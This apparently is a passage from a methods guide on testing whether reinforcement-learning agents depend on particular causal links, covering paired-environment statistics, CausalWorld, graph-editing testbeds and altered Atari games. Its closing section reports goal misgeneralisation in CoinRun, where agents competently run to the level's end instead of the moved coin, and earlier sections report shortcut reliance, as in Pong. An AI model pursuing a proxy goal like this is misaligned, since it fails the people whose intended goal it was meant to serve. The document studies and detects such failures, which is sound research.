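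An agent can behave differently in the two environments and still have the same success rate in both. If 30 episodes succeed only in the base environment and 30 only in the control, the average difference and McNemar's statistic are both zero, although 60 outcomes changed. *Instability Floors* notes that opposing effects can cancel in this way, and that a count of changed outcomes doesn't show their direction. The tester should therefore report both the average difference and the number of changed outcomes. Running the base environment twice with different noise would show how many outcomes change by chance.

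### Several pairs and a plan fixed in advance

Each additional pair tested raises the probability of getting at least one significant result by chance. If a tester runs ten independent pairs with no real effect in any of them and tests each at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

Holm's correction controls this risk. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) applied it to 30 paired comparisons between two models, covering ten types of question and three training runs. The same model scored higher in all 30. The difference was significant in 28 without the correction and in 26 with it.

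No correction for multiple testing is needed when the conclusion requires every test to succeed. Suppose an agent passes only if separate tests, each at the 5 percent significance level, show that its regret is below 0.1 in both rooms. If its true regret is 0.1 or higher in one room, it can pass only if the test for that room is wrong, which happens at most 5 percent of the time.

Comparing a relevant change with an irrelevant one requires a direct test. It is not enough that one pair gives a significant difference and the other doesn't, because the two differences could be almost equal. If both pairs share the same base episodes, the base results cancel:

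(base − altered) − (base − control) = control − altered.

The tester can therefore compare the control and altered environments episode by episode, using the methods above.

Before the first scored episode, the plan should specify which pairs to run, which measure decides the result, how many episodes and training runs to use, how to treat crashed episodes, and what the margin is. It should also specify when to stop, because a tester who keeps adding episodes until the result becomes significant will eventually find an effect that isn't there.

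*Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) shows why the plan should include separate results as well as a pooled one. It compared how well different sets of software tests caught planted bugs. Its main analysis pooled bugs from several programs, but 64 of the 105 discordant results in one comparison came from a single program. Because bugs in the same program are not independent, the pooled test overstated the significance. The researchers had anticipated this and committed to reporting each program separately. They had not calculated in advance how large an effect they could detect, and most programs left almost no room for improvement, so they describe one null result as showing no effect detectable at that design's power.

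### Two strategies in one average

An average can also mislead when there is more than one way to succeed, as in the catapult game, which has a bounce solution and a direct one. The experimenters saved each simulation when the red ball that sets off the catapult hit the lever, ran it for 30 more steps and then continued it in three ways.

| Continuation | Bounce solution | Direct solution | Average success |
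|---|---|---|---|
| No change | succeeds | succeeds | 100% |
| Black ball removed | fails | succeeds | 50% |
| Red ball shrunk | succeeds | fails | 50% |

Pooling the results makes the two changes look equally harmful and hides that each defeats only one solution. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* concludes that whether an object matters depends on the strategy in use.

The case covers only one layout for each solution, and the solutions came from an exhaustive search, so it doesn't show how often trained agents mix strategies. The layouts also differed between strategies. It is also unclear why shrinking the red ball made the direct solution fail. The paper attributes this to a change in the launch, but it also describes the green ball, the projectile, as already in the air.

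The problem could easily arise with a trained agent. In the example with 200 episodes, the agent kept succeeding in 120 and began to fail in 50. It may have used one strategy whose results varied by chance, or two strategies of which only one relied on the altered link. The tester can check by recording which strategy the agent is following at the branch point and analysing the episodes for each strategy separately. This classification should use only what happened before the edit, because if the tester sorted episodes by how they ended, the edit could change which group an episode belonged to.

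### Changing something partway through a task

Branching requires a tester to save and restore the environment, which may be impossible on a live website or with a physical robot. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by deciding at random, at every eligible point in a task, whether to intervene. They then let the agent continue and record the final result. In one experiment, agents handled customers' orders in τ-bench. The intervention was a review by another model, which could approve the agent's next action, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

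One review can change what the agent does next, and so how many later chances for review there are. The researchers therefore distinguish three effects:

- reviewing this action, with later reviews still decided at random
- reviewing this action, with no reviews afterwards
- reviewing every action of a certain kind, compared with never reviewing

In the switch room, these would mean disconnecting the switch now but leaving later disconnections random, disconnecting it now and never again, and disconnecting it every time the agent approaches.

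Estimating the effect with later reviews still random requires only the random assignments. The other two effects also require a statistical model of how the effect varies with what has happened so far, and their intervals are reliable only if the model has the right form. As a check, Sawarni and colleagues ran nine review policies directly, with 456 episodes each. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell within the model's interval.

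One episode can contain many randomised decisions, but they share the same task and history, so the researchers treat the episode as one independent observation. Counting each decision separately would repeat the mistake of counting episodes as training runs.

This design can also reveal differences between kinds of action that an average would hide. On ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing one agent's actions that involved times and calculations raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that group, reviewing its use of one timestamp-building tool raised the score by an estimated 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). But the analysis covered 49 overlapping groups without correcting for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero on average. Sawarni and colleagues therefore recommend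 using such results to choose targets for a separate experiment with its comparisons fixed in advance.

Disconnecting a switch at random several times in an episode makes it unreliable, and a sensible agent may stop using it even when it works. The effect of one disconnection then depends partly on those before it. Allowing at most one disconnection per episode, at a random time, avoids this problem but requires more episodes.

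## Using CausalWorld and testbeds whose causal graph can be changed

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble et al., 2020) introduced a robot simulator that provides much of the control a paired-environment test needs. Its standard tests change the values of variables but not the links between them, so a tester who wants to alter a dependency has to add that change.

### The robot, its tasks and its variables

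CausalWorld simulates TriFinger, an open-source, three-fingered robot that a laboratory can build for about $5,000. In every task the robot has to fill a goal shape with blocks, and the score is the fraction of the goal's volume that the blocks occupy. A cube 6.5 centimetres wide that ends up one centimetre off target scores about 0.85. If the goal needs two equal blocks and only one is in place, the score is 0.5.

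There are eight families of tasks:

- **Pushing:** move one block to a place on the floor.
- **Picking:** lift one block to a given height.
- **Pick and place:** carry one block over a fixed barrier.
- **Stacking two:** put one block on top of another.
- **Towers:** stack several blocks exactly above each other.
- **Stacked blocks:** build a stable structure in which the blocks may be offset.
- **Creative stacked blocks:** do the same when the goal shows only the first and last levels.
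- **General:** reproduce a shape that formed when blocks fell and came to rest.

The robot gets ten seconds per block. The agent receives either a list of numbers, such as joint positions and block velocities, or six images, three of the current scene and three of the goal.

The tester can set the physical variables separately or together, at the start of an episode or partway through. Each variable has a range A for training and a range B for testing on unfamiliar values. The two ranges share at most an endpoint. The table gives some of these ranges in the simulator's units.

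| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block width | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Gravity | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |
| Each colour channel | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |

An *intervention actor* is a small program that reads the exposed variables at each time step and can set them. The user chooses the episodes and steps in which it acts, and can combine several actors. A simple actor picks a new goal position at the start of every episode.

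### Changing one variable

To isolate block mass, the tester draws it from range A in one environment and range B in the other, and keeps everything else at its default value. Matched episodes can share one random number, u, between 0 and 1, which gives masses of 0.015 + 0.030u in the first environment and 0.045 + 0.055u in the second. A block that is fairly light for range A is then paired with one that is fairly light for range B.

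CausalWorld's 12 standard evaluation protocols include this comparison. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (He, Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) lists them as follows, where "pose" means position and orientation.

| Protocol | What varies between episodes | Range |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | nothing | default values |
| P1 | block mass | A |
| P2 | block mass | B |
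| P3 | block size | A |
| P4 | block pose | A |
| P5 | goal pose | A |
| P6 | block pose, goal pose | B |
| P7 | block pose, goal pose, block mass | A |
| P8 | block pose, goal pose, block mass | B |
| P9 | as in P8, plus floor friction | B |
| P10 | everything | A |
| P11 | everything | B |

P1 and P2 are the only two protocols that move a single variable from one range to the other. Moving several at once can hide their effects, which may partly cancel. Block mass is about 2.4 times higher in the middle of range B than in the middle of range A, but gravity is weaker there, so the block's weight is only about 1.6 times higher. A robot lifting blocks in P11 might therefore do better than its result in P2 suggests.

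Holding the other variables at their defaults also limits the conclusion to those defaults. Ahmed and colleagues describe a broader test in which the other variables vary within range A in both environments. This test needs more episodes, but it shows whether the effect of mass holds for blocks of different sizes and on different floors.

### The baseline experiments of 2020

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with three standard learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) on pushing, picking, pick and place, and stacking two blocks. They used three training curricula:

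- the same starting state and goal in every episode
- a new goal pose from range A in every episode
- new values from range A for all the variables in every episode

Five training runs for each combination produced 180 agents. Each protocol ran for 200 episodes. The agents also received a hand-designed reward for steps such as moving the fingers towards the block, because they had no success when rewarded only for goal overlap.

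The agents learned all three single-block tasks, but none learned to stack two blocks. Their stacking scores stayed below 0.5, which suggests that they only pushed the lower block into place. Under the third curriculum, they rarely learned anything, even after 100 million time steps.

In the pushing tasks, agents trained with one fixed goal did well in the default task and when the block started in new places, but poorly when the goal moved. Agents trained with changing goals did well with new goals.

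Moving the goal changes only the value of a variable, but it helps show what the first group had learned. Pushing the block to the goal and pushing it to the usual spot earned the same reward until the goal moved. The robot controllers in *LIBERO-Plus* that ignored their instructions had been trained under similar conditions.

The agents from the third curriculum illustrate a different problem, which is that a failing agent can look robust to mass. An agent that never moves the block usefully will score about equally badly in P1 and P2, so its paired difference will be small. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents needed more training, or that no single strategy works for all the parameter values. The agents could not see the randomised parameters, so they needed one strategy for both light and heavy blocks.

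These experiments date from 2020 and used three general-purpose algorithms that were already two or three years old. Their results are the benchmark's initial baselines and are weak evidence of what current methods can do.

### Later work with the benchmark

He and colleagues used the protocols to test CausalCF, a method meant to give an agent causal knowledge. It trains a separate network to predict how a scene will develop after a change to the goal or the block's mass. It then adds a vector from inside that network to the agent's observations.

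In pushing with changing goals, an ordinary SAC agent reached an average overlap of about 0.8 after 7 million steps, while the agent with the vector passed 0.9. CausalCF equalled or beat the alternatives in 10 of the 12 protocols. All the agents did better on range A than on range B. An agent trained for picking with the pushing vector equalled or beat an agent without a vector in 8 of the 12 protocols. He et al. think this confirms that the vector captures causal mechanisms.

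The evidence for that is thin. If two agents were equally good and never tied, a given one would have a 19 percent chance of winning at least 8 of 12 independent protocols, and here ties count as successes. The paper does not report how many training runs each result is based on. The vector also seems to stay constant between updates, and if so, it contains no information about the particular block in front of the robot. A better comparison would give the other agent a vector of the same length filled with arbitrary constants.

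The two studies also report conflicting results on moving the block. Ahmed and colleagues found that pushing agents coped with new starting positions, whereas He and colleagues found that every agent did worse when the block's pose changed. Seven of the 12 protocols change the pose, but six of them also change something else, so only P4, which changes the pose alone, could resolve the disagreement.

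Learning from images has been difficult. Wang and Jin (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, tried several image-processing networks on pushing and varied the number and timing of the images, but no agent learned. They blame how small the fingers are in the picture and how many combinations of joint positions are possible. They switched to the list of numbers instead. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses images, but in a much easier task where only one finger moves and has to touch a target object before any of the distractors.

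A 2026 experiment by Resani and Shi comes closer to a paired test, although it tests world models rather than agents. They ran two simulations of pushing a block from the same saved state, with the same commands except the first, which moved the joints equally far in opposite directions. If the block's displacement differed between the simulations by at least 2 millimetres at some point, they labelled the case responsive. If it never differed by more than 0.5 millimetres, they labelled the case non-responsive. They discarded cases in between.

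The images contained a visual cue that correlated with this label in training. The researchers then varied the cue and the physics:

| Condition | Correlation between cue and label | Mass and friction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.88 to 0.90 | range A |
| Visual change | about −0.90 | range A |
| Mechanism change | 0 | range B |
| Both | about −0.90 | range B |

Resani and Shi point out that their "mechanism change" alters the physics and also removes the cue's correlation with the label. A drop between the first and third rows could therefore come from either change. Their design also allows cleaner comparisons, since the first two rows differ only in the cue, and the second and fourth differ only in the physics.

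### Why a heavier block does not test a dependency

In both P1 and P2, a given force accelerates a block in inverse proportion to its mass. The protocols therefore measure how well a policy tolerates a new value of one parameter, which is useful to know before deploying a robot, but they do not test whether the agent responds to a changed causal link.

A drop in score from P1 to P2 is also hard to interpret, even as a result about mass, because heavy blocks may be harder to move. An agent trained from scratch on range B would show how much of the drop comes from this difficulty, since it would have trained on heavy blocks.

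Alternatively, the agent might have acted correctly if it had known the mass. Ahmed and colleagues used small networks without memory, which could not estimate the mass from observations of the block over several steps. The tester could check this explanation by training a second agent that receives the mass as an observation. If its score falls much less than the first agent's, lack of information is the more likely problem.

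Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general objection that CausalWorld lets users set attributes such as size and weight, but not the causal relationships between variables. For example, a user cannot change how the robot interacts with objects.

This is right about the physics and the standard protocols, but an intervention actor can read one variable and set another according to a rule. The rule becomes a mechanism of the environment, which the tester can include in one world and leave out of the other.

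### Making mass depend on colour

In this constructed design, a coin toss C makes the block red or blue, and the robot can see the colour. In the base environment, an intervention actor makes every red block heavy (0.06) and every blue block light (0.03). In the altered environment, the actor sets the mass by a second, independent coin toss:

- Base environment: M ← C
- Altered environment: M ← C′

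The declared dependency is the link from colour to mass. Half the blocks in each environment are heavy, so blocks in the altered environment are no heavier on average.

The task has to reward knowing the mass before moving the block. In ordinary pushing, the robot could keep its fingers on the block and correct its course, and the colour would hardly matter. Suppose instead that the robot gets one shove and the block has to slide 10 centimetres to a goal beyond the fingers' reach. A shove with impulse J gives a block of mass m the speed J/m, and friction stops it after a distance of

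d = J² / (2μgm²),

where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the strength of gravity. Doubling the mass cuts the distance to a quarter. A shove that suits the heavy block sends the light one 40 centimetres, and a shove that suits the light block moves the heavy one only 2.5 centimetres. The cube is 6.5 centimetres wide, so either mistake leaves no overlap with the goal. The score is 1 for the right shove and 0 for the wrong one.

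The agent can also nudge the block to see how it moves before choosing a shove, but nudging reduces the reward by 0.25. Before the scored episodes, the agent practises on ten blocks from the same environment with no reward or penalty. In the altered environment, all ten would fit the colour rule by chance in only 1 in 1,024 sessions, so an agent with a memory can almost always learn from practice whether the rule holds.

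| Policy | Reward, base | Reward, altered | Regret, base | Regret, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy: trust the colour in base, nudge in altered | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Always trust the colour | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always nudge | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always use the same shove | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Any policy that treats the two environments alike has a regret of at least 0.125 in one of them. Requiring a regret of at most 0.1 in both would exclude all such policies, but the margin is small, so the tester would need many episodes. Using four colours with four well-separated masses and a penalty of 0.375 for nudging would raise the minimum regret of such policies to about 0.19.

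An agent that trained only in the base environment and gets no practice blocks should always trust the colour. As in the switch rooms without a sign, its losses in the altered environment would show that its reward depends on the link, but not that it had reasoned badly. To test learning, the tester could also change the two colours, so that the agent would have to work out during practice which colour is heavy, or that neither is.

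Several checks are specific to this design:

- **Matching episodes:** C and C′ agree in about half of the episodes. The two environments are then physically identical, so the same commands should produce exactly the same motion.
- **Colour alone:** repainting a block without changing its mass should not affect how far it slides.
- **Order of actors:** if another actor repaints the block after the first has set its mass, the base environment loses its link.
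- **Observations:** the agent must receive the block's colour and must not receive its mass. CausalWorld allows customised observations, so the tester can add the colour to the list of numbers and avoid training on images.
- **Scripts:** simple programs for the policies in the table should earn roughly the predicted rewards. A real simulated block may spin or tip over, which the sliding formula ignores.

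For a control pair, the tester could make the floor's colour match the block's colour in one environment and vary independently of it in the other. Mass follows block colour in both environments, so the agent should behave the same way in each.

### Block weights and editable graphs

Ke and colleagues built two small environments in which an agent sees objects on a five-by-five grid. The first ties weight to colour, much as in the design above. A heavier block can push a lighter one if there is space, but a lighter block cannot move a heavier one. In one version, darker blocks are always heavier, so an agent that has learned the rule could rank a block of a new shade by weight without touching it. In the other, the colours have no natural order, and the agent has to push the blocks to learn which are heavier.

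The second is the chemistry environment, so named because its objects change colour as if they were reacting. When the agent recolours one object, the objects that depend on it, directly or through others, may change too. Each object has a table of probabilities specifying how its colour depends on its causes. The agent's goal is to match a target picture within a fixed number of steps.

Here the user can specify the graph itself. In a chain, each object affects the next. In a collider, several objects affect one other object, so each action changes at most one further object. In a full graph, each object affects all later ones.

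Ke and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 sequences of 100 random actions to predict what happens after each action, then used the predictions to choose actions towards a goal. In the chemistry environment with five objects and five colours, chains and full graphs were much harder than colliders. Networks with a separate module for each object did best in almost every case.

In the block-pushing environment, most networks predicted fairly well, but many did only slightly better than random when they had to reach a goal, especially with more objects. The researchers therefore conclude that tests of causal learning should include a task in which the agent acts.

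The comparison of chains with colliders shows which structures are hard to learn. It is not a paired-environment test, because each network was tested on the same kind of graph it trained on. For a paired test, the tester would train an agent on one graph and then run it on a copy of that graph with one link missing.

In a chain of five objects, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5, with nearly deterministic colour changes, recolouring object 3 can correct objects 3, 4 and 5 in one step. If the tester removes the link from 3 to 4, the agent needs a second step, recolouring object 4, which then corrects object 5. If the step limit is five, an agent could succeed in both environments without using any of the links, by setting every object directly from 1 to 5. Both environments are still solvable with a limit of two steps, but only by an agent that uses the links that remain.

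Later studies have mostly used the chemistry environment to test whether a method can recover the graph, though recovering the graph does not show that an agent would use it when acting. *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (2022) compares recovered graphs with the true ones for four structures of ten objects, and also tests colour matching. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) introduces a method called CDL and adds positions that change randomly at every step and do not affect the colours. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025), CDL and a newer method both recover the collider's links.

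### Graphs that switch during an episode

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* uses the switching version of the chemistry environment, in which the colour of the root (the first object) determines the graph. A red root produces a chain in one setting and a fork in the other, and any other colour produces the full graph. An agent can therefore change the graph during an episode by recolouring the root.

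The paper's method groups the environment's states and learns a separate causal graph for each group. During training, the agent earns a bonus for visiting states where it is unsure which links exist. It also sets variables directly to check whether others change.

For the tests, the researchers corrupted some of the observed colours with noise and measured how accurately each method predicted the next state. They also used the predictions to plan actions in a colour-matching task. They ran every experiment eight times. The table gives the results when the colours of two objects were corrupted.

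| Method | Accuracy, fork | Accuracy, chain | Reward, fork | Reward, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 63.2 ± 13.9% | 52.0 ± 6.6% | 14.7 ± 2.8 | 13.8 ± 3.8 |
| FCDL (graph depends on the state) | 57.8 ± 9.9% | 50.7 ± 10.1% | 14.0 ± 2.0 | 11.2 ± 3.5 |
| CDL (one fixed graph) | 35.6 ± 1.9% | 34.9 ± 1.6% | 9.4 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 0.6 |
| Ordinary network (no graph) | 31.1 ± 1.7% | 28.7 ± 3.7% | 6.5 ± 0.5 | 7.4 ± 0.7 |

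The two methods that let the graph depend on the state clearly did better than the other two. The new method's lead over FCDL is much less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the eight runs, the standard error is about 6 points for the 5.4-point lead in accuracy on the fork, and about 1.8 for the lead of 2.7 in reward on the chain.

These scores pool steps with a red root and steps with other roots, so they do not directly show whether an agent changes its behaviour when the graph switches. The noise also means that a method may fail because it misread a colour rather than because it had the wrong graph. Scoring the two kinds of step separately, without noise, would show whether the agent plans differently under each graph.

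Even then, the agent would be following a mechanism that had stayed the same throughout its training, the rule that links the root's visible colour to the graph. A tester could declare that rule as the dependency and change it so that a blue root, instead of a red one, turns the full graph into a chain. An agent that had learned to plan for a chain whenever the root was red would then make mistakes with red and blue roots but behave as before with other colours.

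## Altered Atari games as tests of shortcuts

Atari games have been a standard test of reinforcement learning for over a decade, but a high score doesn't show what an agent responds to. The usual software, the Arcade Learning Environment, runs the original game programs. Their source code is not public, so a tester can't easily change a rule. Researchers have instead rewritten the games or edited a game's memory while it runs.

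### Rewriting the games

*TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary et al., 2019) provides rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that let a tester pause a game, change its state or rules, and let the agent continue. The tester can then check claims that people made after watching agents play. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Trained agents sometimes clear a whole column, which lets the ball slip behind the wall and destroy many more bricks. Researchers had described this as a learned strategy of digging tunnels.

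Tosch and colleagues gave an agent boards on which a single brick blocked an otherwise finished tunnel, repeating the test for every brick. An agent that digs tunnels on purpose should aim for that brick. Instead, the agent cleared one column near the centre very quickly and took about the same time to clear most of the others. It hit the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like, so its tunnels were probably a by-product of that habit. The same agent did well from most of 72 launch angles, including some it may never have seen in training, though it sometimes got stuck hitting the ball straight up and down.

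In Amidar, the player crosses a maze while avoiding enemies, which seem to follow fixed loops in the original game. Moving an enemy in that version would have no effect, because it would jump to the next position on its list. The rewritten game lets the tester replace the list with another rule, such as chasing the player on sight. When the experimenters placed enemies near the agent and disabled its jump button, the agent died quickly under every rule except the original one. They suggest that such agents may have memorised the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies. That is plausible, but enemies that chase the player also make the game harder, so even an agent that had learned to avoid enemies might die more often.

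### The opponent's paddle in Pong

HackAtari, a collection of altered Atari games, mostly avoids the problem of difficulty by making games easier. Its best-known example is Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent controls one paddle, and a simple program controls the other, moving it up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The opponent's height therefore tracks the ball's height, so an agent can use either one to decide where to put its own paddle.

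Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, broke this link with an edit called LazyEnemy. With b for the ball's height and e for the height of the opponent's paddle, the two versions are:

- **Base environment:** e moves towards b at every step.
- **Altered environment:** e moves towards b while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, and stays fixed while it is travelling towards the agent.

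The opponent's paddle now stops being informative exactly when the agent needs to know where the ball is going. It has the same role as the floor in the grass-and-sand maze.

The tester has to understand the game's inner workings to make this edit. Pong stores the opponent's height in two memory cells, but the program overwrites one of them at the next step without using its value. Changing that cell has no effect, so the experimenters had to change the other.

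A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained with PPO on the original game averaged 16.0 on that game and −12.6 against the frozen opponent. Random play averaged −20.1. PPO agents trained against the frozen opponent reached 18.1, so the altered game is no harder for this kind of agent to learn.

This is good evidence that the original agents' success depended on how the opponent moved. It doesn't quite establish that they steered by the opponent's paddle, because a network could also fail when the paddle and ball are in an unfamiliar arrangement. A tester could separate these explanations by recording where the agent puts its own paddle. An agent that steers by the opponent's paddle should tend to stop level with it when it is frozen.

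### Why attention maps missed the shortcut

An importance map marks the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choice. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles. An observer could easily conclude that the agent tracks the ball and watches the opponent's paddle to hit the ball past it.

The same map would fit an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Such an agent might still need the ball, for example to judge when it will arrive. Delfosse and colleagues explain that a map indicates that an object matters to a decision, but not why or how the agent uses it. The two explanations make different predictions only when the opponent stops tracking the ball, which never happens in the original game. Tosch and colleagues also found a case in which such maps were misleading, and they recommend experiments to decide between explanations that fit the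 same map.

### The 2025 comparison of agents and people

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, expanded HackAtari to more than 224 variations and used it for a much larger study. The main comparison covers 17 games, with one to four variations of each. The paper lists 32 variations in total, as does a caption, although the text gives the total as 30. The agents trained only on the original games, mostly for 200 million frames. Each agent then played 30 episodes per game, with at least three evaluation seeds.

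To compare games with different scoring systems, the researchers subtract the score of random play in each version and calculate

performance change = [(altered − random in altered) − (original − random in original)] / |original − random in original|.

A value of 0 means no change, and −100 percent means the agent scores the same as random play. In this study, PPO's score in Pong fell from 18 to −15, a change of about −85 percent.

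For 15 of the games, people also played the original and one variation. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The number of people was probably 128. The paper gives that figure in some places and 134 in another, but its appendix reports that 160 people finished and 128 remained after exclusions.

People improved on 13 of the 15 games, but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The agents that learned from images usually did much worse. Even IMPALA, which combines a distributed training method with a more complex network than most of the others, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the edits.

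| Game and edit | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
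| Bank Heist: two banks become police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA's score barely dropped in Pong. The other five algorithms that learned from images, including i-DQN (published in 2025), all dropped to scores between −13 and −18. The Pong shortcut is therefore common, but an agent can learn to play well without relying on it so heavily.

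The study also tested agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image. One kind, which chooses its actions with a decision tree, lost less than 30 percent on 9 of the 15 games. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops.

### Does "easier for people" mean easier for the agent?

Blüml and colleagues chose simplifications because an agent that does worse in a harder game might have learned the right skill but be unable to adapt it. If an edit makes a game easier for people, a drop in the agent's performance is hard to attribute to the game's difficulty. Human players serve a similar purpose to the informed solver in earlier sections, by showing that someone who plays sensibly can do at least as well after the edit.

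Kangaroo is a problem for this argument. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey while monkeys attack her, and she can earn points by punching them. Without the monkeys and falling coconuts, people can walk safely to the joey, and in the 2024 experiments their average score rose from 2,344 to 12,200. But PPO agents trained from scratch on the safe version scored 0, as did the agents trained on the original. The same happened in Donkey Kong when the experimenters removed the barrels.

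The edit had made the game easier to play but harder to learn by trial and error. Random play also scored 0 in the safe version, so a new agent would seldom find any reward to learn from. People could read that the aim was to reach the joey. An agent's zero in safe Kangaroo is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, although it does suggest that the agent had learned to collect points from monkeys and not to complete the level. (These agents trained for only 10 million frames, and longer training might have helped.)

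For a claim about a learning method, retraining agents of the same design is a better check on a game's difficulty than testing people. Pong is the most convincing case in the collection because it passes both checks.

Subtracting the random-play score is also a useful check, but it can produce odd results. In Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62 when an edit left only the top two pins. Random play scored 90 on the edited version, so the formula gives a loss of more than half, and Bowling is listed among IMPALA's ten large drops.

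### What people could learn during the test

The people had 15 minutes with the altered game and could change their strategy as they played, while the agents' networks were frozen. The comparison therefore mixes what people carried over from the original game with what they learned about the altered one.

Giving the agents the same 15 minutes would probably not have closed the gap. At the console's usual 60 frames per second, 15 minutes is about 54,000 frames, and most of the agents had trained on 200 million. But that comparison would measure how fast people and agents learn, and an agent can learn slowly without having relied on a shortcut. Comparing people's first few lives in the altered game with the agents' scores would come closer to testing what each had learned beforehand.

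The people may also have had more information than the agents. The consent form calls the changes unknown, but the sample instruction page for Freeway says "All cars are stopped," which an agent had to notice from the screen. Responding to a change after being told about it is a different test from having to discover it, as with the sign in the switch rooms.

Everyone played the altered version last, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra 15 minutes of practice rather than from the edit. A second group that played the original game twice would have shown how much practice helped. The researchers say the drop in Ms. Pac-Man may have occurred because people were tired or because they had learned a safe route that didn't work in the new maze.

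The human results are also less certain than an improvement in 13 of 15 games suggests. Some games had as few as eight players. In 7 of the 13 games where people improved, including Pong, the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. The same people played both versions, so an analysis of each person's change might give a clearer answer. In some games, beginners also scored too low on the original version for their scores to fall much. The average person lost the original Pong by about 15 points, while PPO won by 18.

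### Edits that change several things

Some of the edits change much more than one declared dependency. In Bank Heist, the player robs banks while escaping from the police. The edit replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player and changes the points for a robbery. All the image-based agents tested scored 0, but this could be because they relied on a shortcut, could not escape, or had fewer banks to rob. People's scores also fell slightly, so the edit fails the study's own test for a simplification.

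Small details of an edit can reverse the result. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road. The main edit stops all the cars and moves some of them to set positions, and PPO's score falls from 31 to 8. Another edit also stops the cars, apparently at the edge of the screen, and PPO's score rises to 39. IMPALA shows the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the first version and 11 in the second. If a tester used only one of these edits, their conclusion about whether either agent copes well with stopped cars could depend on which edit they chose.

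One possible explanation is that PPO had learned to wait for nearby cars to pass. That is a sensible rule in the original game, but it could leave the chicken waiting forever beside a parked car. The tester could check this by recording where the chicken stops.

### Unfamiliar images

A neural network can fail on a new image even when the rules have not changed. Turning Breakout's paddle and ball red cut PPO's score from 391 to 4, but it scored 413 when all the bricks were turned red. In Boxing, recolouring the agent's fighter cut its score from 99 to −1. These edits are control pairs, so an agent's failure on them is a reason to be cautious when interpreting its failures after a rule change.

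Frozen cars and missing monkeys also produce images that the agent never saw in training, and it may fail because the images are unfamiliar. Results from the object-based agents partly answer this objection. Colour changes barely affected these agents, but they still did badly after most changes to the gameplay, so unfamiliar colours can't be the whole explanation. An unfamiliar arrangement of objects could still confuse them.

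Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that results from stylised Atari games may not carry over to more realistic tasks, and that the size of a drop in performance is hard to interpret without a common scale of difficulty for the edits. They also acknowledge that researchers might tune their agents to these edits as the benchmark becomes popular, but argue that an agent that trained only on the original game and solved enough variations would probably have learned the intended task. The paper's title is broader than its claim, since a footnote defines "intelligence" as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications.

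### The coin in CoinRun

In most of these games, an agent that relied on a shortcut plays badly once the shortcut stops working. An agent can also still act skilfully but pursue the wrong goal. Delfosse and colleagues describe an example from Langosco and colleagues (2022), who studied CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so going right earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still tended to run to the end of the level. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in a new situation the agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

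CoinRun automatically generates levels with different layouts and backgrounds. This variety didn't help the agents distinguish the coin from the end of the level, because the coin was at the end of every level they had seen.

As with the pill in the grass-and-sand maze, moving the coin doesn't show what the agent is looking for instead. It could be heading right or heading for the wall at the end. A mirrored level, with the start on the right and the end on the left, would show which.

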